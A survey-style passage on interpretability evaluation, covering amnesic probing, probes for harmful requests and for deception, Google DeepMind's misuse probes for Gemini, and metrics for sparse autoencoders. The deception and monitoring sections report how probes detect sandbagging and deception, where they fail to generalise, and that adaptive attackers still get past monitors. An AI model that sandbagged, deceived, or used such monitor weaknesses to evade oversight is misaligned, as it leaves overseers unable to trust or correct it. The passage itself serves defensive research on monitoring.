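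Most of the information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on the full dataset, starting from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. This lower accuracy was again about the same whether or not tense varied in training. In a synthetic task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and a probe could still detect an irrelevant letter inserted at random into half the strings. Smaller networks retained less of this information, so spare capacity may partly explain why networks keep information they don't need.

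The control was imperfect because the rule that sorted sentences by tense agreed with existing labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. The design also shows only that the task did not require tense. A model trained on ordinary data might still use tense, and testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

### Amnesic probing

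*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property when predicting words. It used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to delete the property from BERT's activations, then checked whether BERT's predictions got worse.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier relies on. For one direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is *h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*, which has no component along *w*.
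3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, and repeat until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Deleting anything from the activations could hurt the model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. In one, they deleted the same number of random directions. In the other, they supplied the correct labels again, retrained the last layer and checked whether accuracy recovered. BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94 percent.

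| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
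| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries well, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was deleted. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deleting a property hurt BERT's predictions (a rank correlation of about 0.09). With six properties, only a near-perfect correlation would have been statistically significant, so the phrase-boundary result is the stronger evidence.

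Even that example depends on whether BERT's input includes the word it is predicting, as it did in the table. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7 percent. Deleting information about phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points, and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Random deletions lowered it by less than half a point. The effect was larger when they deleted the boundary information from certain middle layers, so BERT may use this information before the last layer.

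The pattern of errors also suggests that BERT uses some of the information to narrow down which words could fill a gap. With the word hidden and information about the 12 part-of-speech tags deleted, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". Part of speech narrows the choice much more for a determiner, which has few candidates, than for a noun, which has thousands.

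A deletion that doesn't hurt performance can also mislead, because the model may still use the deleted property. INLP removes only the information a linear classifier can detect, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

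### Objections to deletion

The main objection is that deletion may remove more than the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that this can happen even in favorable conditions. Suppose that a model predicts people's professions, that separate parts of its activations represent profession and gender, and that the gender part alone predicts gender perfectly. A standard linear classifier trained to predict gender uses the boundary with the widest margin, or distance to the nearest examples. If profession correlates with gender among those examples, giving profession some weight widens the margin, so the classifier uses profession even though it doesn't need it for perfect accuracy. Deleting the classifier's direction then damages the profession information, and a researcher may conclude from the drop in the model's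 accuracy that the model had been using gender. In experiments on four datasets, this damage grew with the correlation between the deleted concept and the model's task, until the model was guessing at random.

The random-direction control should detect the cruder forms of damage, and it did when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They compared INLP with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For dependency labels, both methods deleted 41 directions, while INLP deleted 779. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after deleting the property and after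 deleting the same number of random directions.

| Method | Dependency labels: property / random | 45 tags: property / random | 12 tags: property / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The gentler methods passed the control every time. Their results support Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but the effects are far smaller. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's accuracy by 7 to 15 points, whereas the original experiment had suggested a near-total collapse. The objection about correlated features still applies in part, because the average vectors for two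 labels also differ in anything that correlates with the label.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) suggests changing the property's value instead of deleting it. The paper studied sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must be singular to agree with "boy". After altering BERT's activations, the researchers used separately trained probes to measure how fully the subject's grammatical number had changed as intended and how well the other noun's number was preserved. INLP scored 0.33 and 0.78, with a harmonic mean of 0.46. A method that used the same classifiers to push the activations toward the opposite number scored 1.00 and 0.72, with a harmonic mean of 0.83.

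One explanation is that every English noun is singular or plural, so a vector with number deleted corresponds to no possible sentence. Swapping singular for plural produces a vector that does, and the effect on the verb is easier to interpret. But the probes used to check the deletion had not been trained on vectors without number either, so INLP's low score may partly reflect the probes' failure on unfamiliar data.

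### Probes that work on new data but barely affect the model

Performance on new data doesn't establish use either. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), experimenters trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They also added each probe's direction to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, while it judged whether such statements were true. For false statements, they measured

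effect = (*D*ₛ − *D*f) / (*D*t − *D*f)

*D* is the average probability of answering "true" minus that of answering "false". The subscripts t and f stand for true and false statements, and s for false statements after the shift. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones.

The direction from logistic regression, the usual linear probe, had an effect of 0.13, while the difference between the average activations for true and false statements had an effect of 0.77. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The proposed explanation, which resembles Kumar and colleagues' argument, is that logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from other features. This helps it separate the examples but moves it away from the direction that later layers respond to. In the 70-billion-parameter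 version of the model, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58.

A direction can also affect a model when probes trained on the same data classify poorly. One computed from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 on the smaller model, even though probes trained on that text did worse than chance at classifying statements as true or false in some datasets. This case is less clear-cut because likelihood and truth correlate strongly among the Spanish statements.

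### Probes for harmful requests

Like the sleeper-agent detector, a monitor for harmful requests only has to detect them, but that includes requests nobody has collected yet. Several studies had reported near-perfect probes for harmful requests, and Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduced their results in *False Sense of Security*. Using seven models from three families, they trained each probe on one dataset of harmless instructions and one of harmful questions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets was above 98 percent. They then tested the probes on three other datasets, and some of the results follow.

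| Model and harmful training set | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the drops as 15 to 99 points, though some drops on Dolly were only 4 or 5 points. On the harmful datasets, every drop was at least 56 points. The probes classified most new prompts as harmless, whatever they contained. Accuracy on a set of purely harmful prompts depends heavily on the probe's threshold, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the probe had learned the wrong direction or only needed a new threshold.

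Their other experiments suggest that the probes found the wrong direction. They had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly accepted 83 to 100 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

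A simple baseline could have exposed the problem earlier. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100 percent accuracy on the original test, mostly above 95, so the two training datasets were easy to tell apart by wording alone. When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, three of the models were right at least 96 percent of the time on both the familiar and the new datasets, so they could make the distinction that the probes had missed.

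### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to define than a harmful request, and probes for it vary more. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied a popular way to train such probes. The model receives an instruction to be honest or deceptive, followed by the beginning of a simple factual statement. The statement is the same under both instructions, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction. They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7 percent, the training facts 2.5 percent and the choice of tokens 0.6 percent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0 percent.

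These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma. But the finding makes a single published score hard to interpret, because instructions written differently could have produced a very different score.

On ten deception datasets, probes using the standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. The best single wording, chosen on separate examples, reached 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset from a list based on types of deception gave 0.797. This result is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the wordings after seeing the test results, though their experiments on synthetic data suggest that matching the wording to the type of deception can work when the type is known in advance. On one dataset, where models come under pressure to contradict facts they know, the standard probe scored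 0.374, which is worse than chance, and the probe with the best-matched wording scored 0.697. Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

So a probe trained in one setting may fail in another, even if deception is easy to read in both. Yoo and Skapars (2026) investigated why in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), where AUROC was 0.71, 0.87 and 0.61. They then took the 100 main directions of variation in the role-playing activations and used examples from the test datasets to train new probes along those directions. AUROC rose to between 0.87 and 0.95, so the information was present in directions that the original probe could have used.

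Yoo and Skapars used labeled test examples to search for the most useful of these directions and found that about 8 to 15 were enough. Probes restricted to those directions, but still trained only on role-playing, improved from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. A developer wouldn't have those labels, so they also had a language model describe each direction and judge how general it was. This method achieved 78 percent of the improvement on insider trading but only 25 percent on sandbagging.

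*Rift* (2026) reports evidence of broader transfer. It describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which makes different models comparable. A detector built on Qwen recognized deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two models from other developers. Detection also transferred between languages, even when honest prompts were padded to the length of the deceptive ones. However, transfer across models or languages does not establish transfer across kinds of deception, which is where Natarajan and colleagues had trouble.

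### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The best case for probes comes from a system in actual use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the monitors Google now runs on Gemini. Every test set differed in kind from the training and validation data. They compared classifiers by a weighted average of error rates:

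weighted error = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Attacks are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms would affect many more people than there are attackers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
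|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe, short training data | 0.3 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, with long training data | 0.6 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Selected probe, short training data | 0.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt, yet its weighted error was only 6.2 percent. It probably missed them because it averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short request has little effect on the result. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it had the same problem unless its training data included long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe avoids that expense by scoring every window of ten tokens and keeping the highest score. However, it risks flagging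 long harmless prompts, which offer many chances for a high score. One related design flagged 82 percent of them.

Wang and colleagues concluded that probes inherently learn superficial patterns. The Gemini results are evidence against that, and the training data probably explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues' probes only had to separate two datasets, which they could do by wording alone. Kramár and colleagues' training data covered a single kind of misuse and included multi-turn conversations and harmless security questions that resemble attacks, so wording was a less reliable guide. Their selected probe flagged 6.7 percent of new harmless security questions, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of alarming but harmless questions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

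When Google's probe was uncertain, about 8 percent of the time, Kramár and colleagues passed the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide, and it cost roughly a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

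## Reconstruction and sparsity as measures of sparse autoencoders

Researchers have judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly by reconstruction and sparsity, because SAEs train without labels and so can't be judged by accuracy as probes are.

### The superposition hypothesis

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. A space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can use these to represent the extra features. Because the directions overlap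 slightly, features interfere with one another, but the interference stays small if only a few are active at once.

According to this hypothesis, an activation vector *x* is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ

The directions *f* are the same for every input, and for any one token nearly all the amounts *a* are zero. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Researchers observe only the sum and have to work out both the directions and the amounts.

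### How a sparse autoencoder works

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard design, which has four parts.

1. The encoder computes *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*). Each latent takes a weighted sum of the activations, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero.
2. The sparse code *z* is the resulting list, with one number per latent. After training, nearly all of them are zero.
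3. The decoder computes the reconstruction *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*. Each column of *D* is one latent's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values.
4. The loss is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …), the squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Training adjusts *W*ₑ, *D*, *b* and *c* to lower it.

The penalty adds up the sizes of the latents because a count of nonzero latents changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Each direction must also have length one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without making *z* sparser, by shrinking *z* and lengthening the directions to compensate.

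Penalizing the size of latent values makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. If an SAE has one latent with a correct value of 1, and λ is 1, training minimizes (1 − *z*)² + *z*. The minimum is at *z* = 1/2, half the correct value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, a design that keeps the *k* largest latents for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. In JumpReLU SAEs, each latent has a learned threshold and is set to zero below it.

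### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents with a nonzero value on one input. Explained variance compares the squared error with that of always guessing the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (mean of ‖*x* − average *x*‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. This measure treats all errors of the same size alike, although some matter much more to the model than others. Researchers therefore also insert the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activations, let the later layers run, and measure how well the model predicts the next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Loss recovered compares this with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

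loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0 nats, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, and the loss with zeros is 12. Loss recovered is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95 percent. But the extra 0.5 nats means the model typically gives the correct token only about 61 percent of the probability it gave before. The score is high because zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison.

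The same thing happened with a real SAE. When Gao and colleagues inserted the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2 percent, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. They consider this comparison more natural than loss recovered. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports the plain increase in loss instead.

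### From good reconstruction to true features

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, a dictionary containing those directions can reconstruct each activation with few latents and little error. Researchers have often relied on the converse, treating low error with few latents as a sign that an SAE has found the features. They usually compare designs by plotting error against L0, and prefer the one with less error at each L0.

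The people who built the best-known SAEs were more cautious. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. They tried the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, but it did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents looked. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance. The team called the training loss "a useful proxy" because SAEs with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but also "an imperfect metric".

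The inference fails if another dictionary reconstructs just as well. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with a separate latent for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, so it would have the best possible error and L0. But it would explain nothing, because its latents wouldn't show what different activations have in common. Real SAEs are finite, but a wider dictionary still makes low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues therefore consider it unfair to compare the errors of SAEs of different widths.

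SAEs of ordinary width can also reconstruct well while learning different dictionaries. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compared SAEs trained with limited computing power from different random starting points. Reconstruction could appear to have converged even when the similarity between two SAEs' directions was within 1.5 percent of that expected between random dictionaries.

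### A test with 3,200 known features

Researchers can test the inference directly by making artificial activations from features they have chosen. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them, in varying amounts. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the number of features and roughly how many were active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

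In one version of the data, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71 percent of the variance and recovered 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of which were among the most common.

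TopK was the exception, recovering 43 percent of the features in the realistic version and 99.9 percent in the easier one. At least when features were equally common, the data contained enough information to find them, which answers the objection that the task was impossible. The result also shows how much a detail can matter, because BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in applying its limit to a batch instead of to each input.

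The contrast between 71 percent of the variance and 9 percent of the features is less dramatic than it looks, because common features account for much of the variance. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9 percent of features make up nearly 60 percent of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that found only those features would explain much of the variance.

That can't explain the version with equally common features. The likely reason there is that, with 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, some direction is always fairly close to any vector. Suppose we take 3,200 random directions, choose the one closest to a given vector, subtract its contribution, and repeat until we have used 20. By a rough calculation, this would explain at least three quarters of the variance without any learning, so an explained variance of 67 percent is very weak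 evidence here.

### Why training can favor the wrong features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the correct features reconstruct worse than incorrect ones when L0 is lower than the number of features that are really active.

Suppose an SAE can use only one latent to represent two features, "North America" and "country". Both features have size 1, they lie at right angles, and half of the inputs with "North America" also have "country". A latent that points at "North America" misses "country", and its average squared error is 0.50. If the latent tilts about 32 degrees toward "country", its error rises a little on inputs with "North America" alone but falls much more on inputs with both, so the average drops to 0.19. Training therefore produces a latent that mixes the two features.

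Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran an experiment with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. Since they knew the features, they could build the correct SAE by hand. With L0 set to 5, the correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, while a trained SAE whose latents mixed features together had an error of 2.73. A researcher who compared the two on a plot of error against L0 would discard the correct one. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct SAE is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it.

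Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem. A latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component of the "Harry Potter" feature, because the absence of one slightly predicts the other. Setting L0 too high also produced mixed latents but left many correct, while setting it too low damaged every latent. Researchers usually treat a lower L0 as better or at least harmless, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

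### Random directions in a real model

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using three baselines. They kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model.

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
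- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random, while the thresholds and directions are learned.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions start out random and may move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on explained variance, explanation scores and two other measures. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most relevant latent identifies a concept such as sentiment, where chance is 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others, for example changing the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French. The table gives the main results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with an L0 of 160.

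| Measure | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, partly because the best scores come from different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 on sparse probing. The frozen decoder explained 57 percent of the variance and scored 0.55 on causal editing, while the frozen encoder explained 48 percent and scored 0.64. The causal editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, barely below the frozen decoder's score.

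The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to the trained SAE, but it isn't a true null baseline because its latents can still turn partway toward real features. A latent that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature nearly orthogonal to that direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within reach of any latent, but a latent could still align with it partially. Their stricter test, which required a similarity of 0.95, is more convincing. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but sparse probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

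Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Training therefore helps, and its benefit shows up more reliably in explained variance than in the other measures. But an SAE whose directions have hardly moved from random ones can still achieve much of a typical score, so a published score means little unless it is compared with that of such an SAE. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

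### SynthSAEBench and Matching Pursuit

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger set of artificial data that resembles a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" only when "animal" is. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

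The benchmark measures explained variance and two scores that require knowing the true features. The first pairs latents with features and averages their cosine similarities. The second, F1, measures how well each latent's firing matches the presence of its closest feature; false alarms and misses both lower it.

The most informative result concerns Matching Pursuit SAEs. An ordinary encoder computes all the latents at once, but Matching Pursuit chooses them one at a time:

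1. Start with the whole activation vector as the remainder.
2. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Subtract that latent's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat until *k* choices have been made.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance of the five designs but did poorly on both scores that use the true features. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, which should make reconstruction harder. Explained variance fell for every other design but rose for Matching Pursuit, even as its recovery of the true features got worse. This is probably because each latent it selects can correct whatever error the previous ones left. When directions overlap, a latent can help correct that error even if it corresponds to nothing in the input.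 Bricken and colleagues had chosen a simple encoder in 2023 partly because they had seen significant overfitting with standard dictionary-learning methods.

Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, had poor explained variance but recovered the features best, with an F1 of up to about 0.88. They have to reconstruct the input several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger and larger groups, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs on real language models, also found that Matryoshka SAEs were good at detecting and separating concepts despite scoring worse on the older measures.

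Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data and got a different ranking. They measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | Recovery, *k* = 20 | Explained variance, *k* = 100 | Recovery, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
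| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Here Matryoshka was the worst at recovering features, perhaps because the two teams used different training settings and measures of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues correctly present the table as further evidence that explained variance can be high when recovery is low. But ranking the designs by explained variance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by recovery. The two orders are identical at *k* = 20, and at *k* = 100 only JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are almost tied, swap places. Explained variance seems to be a poor measure of how many features an SAE has found, but a better way to tell which of several similar SAEs has found more.

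### Whether good reconstruction is necessary

The usual defense of reconstruction error is that low error is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. Bricken and colleagues wanted to explain what a whole layer of the model does, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct remains unexplained. Gao and colleagues add that the missing part might contain the features that matter most for the model's behavior. An SAE used to check a model for dangerous knowledge could therefore miss some of that knowledge.

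An SAE with lower reconstruction error is not necessarily better, though it is hard to dispute that a complete explanation of a model's activations must reconstruct them accurately. When L0 was set too low in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, the correct SAE had the higher error, and nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. An incomplete SAE can also be useful. An SAE that accurately found a tenth of a model's features would reconstruct badly, but it would help someone studying those features more than one that mixed all the model's features together.

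Rajamanoharan and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that a faithful, sparse and interpretable description of a model's activations would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis were false. On this view, SAEs should be judged by whether they help with practical tasks, and failing to recover "true features" is not a serious objection.

### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. The superposition hypothesis is true of the artificial data by construction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. They also note that the benchmark reproduces several findings from language models. One is the result for Matryoshka SAEs. Another is the advantage of ordinary supervised probes, which detected the benchmark's features much better than any SAE, with an average F1 of 0.97.

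The lower-bound argument assumes that artificial data are easier than real activations in every respect, but Korznikov and colleagues' data may be harder in one respect because their features are more crowded. One measure of crowding is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its closest neighbor. It is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. It is more than twice as high for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Random directions also may not represent learned ones well. The small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* arranged their features in complex geometric patterns, and a large model might similarly separate features that often occur together.

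The synthetic experiments provide a clear counterexample, which is enough to refute the general claim that an SAE with good reconstruction has found the true features. But they can't be used to estimate what share of a language model's features an SAE finds. That share would depend on how many features there are, how common they are and how they overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how to set these values realistically.

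Korznikov and colleagues found that frozen versions of TopK scored nearly as well as the trained version on Gemma, and concluded that TopK's success on artificial data was an artifact of the simplified setup. But they based this conclusion on scores that, by their own argument, cannot distinguish learned features from random ones. Those scores would be about the same whether TopK recovered many of Gemma's features or very few.

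## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods on practical tasks

Researchers can test whether an SAE helps with a task that has a measurable outcome, even if they don't know the language model's true features. Several teams did this in 2025, comparing SAEs with methods that take much less effort, and most of the results were bad for SAEs.

### Detection, steering and discovery

Whether an SAE is useful depends on the task. In detection, the goal is to tell whether an input contains a known concept, such as harmful intent, and the simple baseline is a linear probe on the activations. In steering, the goal is to change the model's behavior, for example to make it bring baseball into its answers. A researcher can do this with an SAE by forcing the relevant latent to a high value while the model generates text, and the simple baseline is to ask for baseball in the prompt. In discovery,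 nobody has named the concept yet, and a researcher looks through the latents that fire for something unexpected.

An SAE can do well at one practical task and badly at another. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had them search 131,072 latents for the one that best represented it. The best agent's latents scored 92.9 out of 100 at separating texts with the concept from similar texts without it, close to the 98.9 scored by latents that experts had picked. In steering, the best agent's latents scored only 31.5, against 57.8 for the experts' latents. The design may have widened that gap, because some of the expert latents came from public presets for steering.

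### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported negative results for SAEs in 2025. The team had put a lot of work into SAEs and had released the Gemma Scope collection. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, SAEs should already make some ordinary task easier.

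The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful requests in prompts unlike the training data because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector and can pick up many accidental cues. They thought a probe limited to a few SAE latents would have to rely on meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, and would therefore work better on new data.

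The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless instructions from Alpaca. To make the task harder, the team gave some harmful requests a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop a model from refusing, for instance by having it play a character. They also placed harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words. The new test prompts used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 new test prompts. The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

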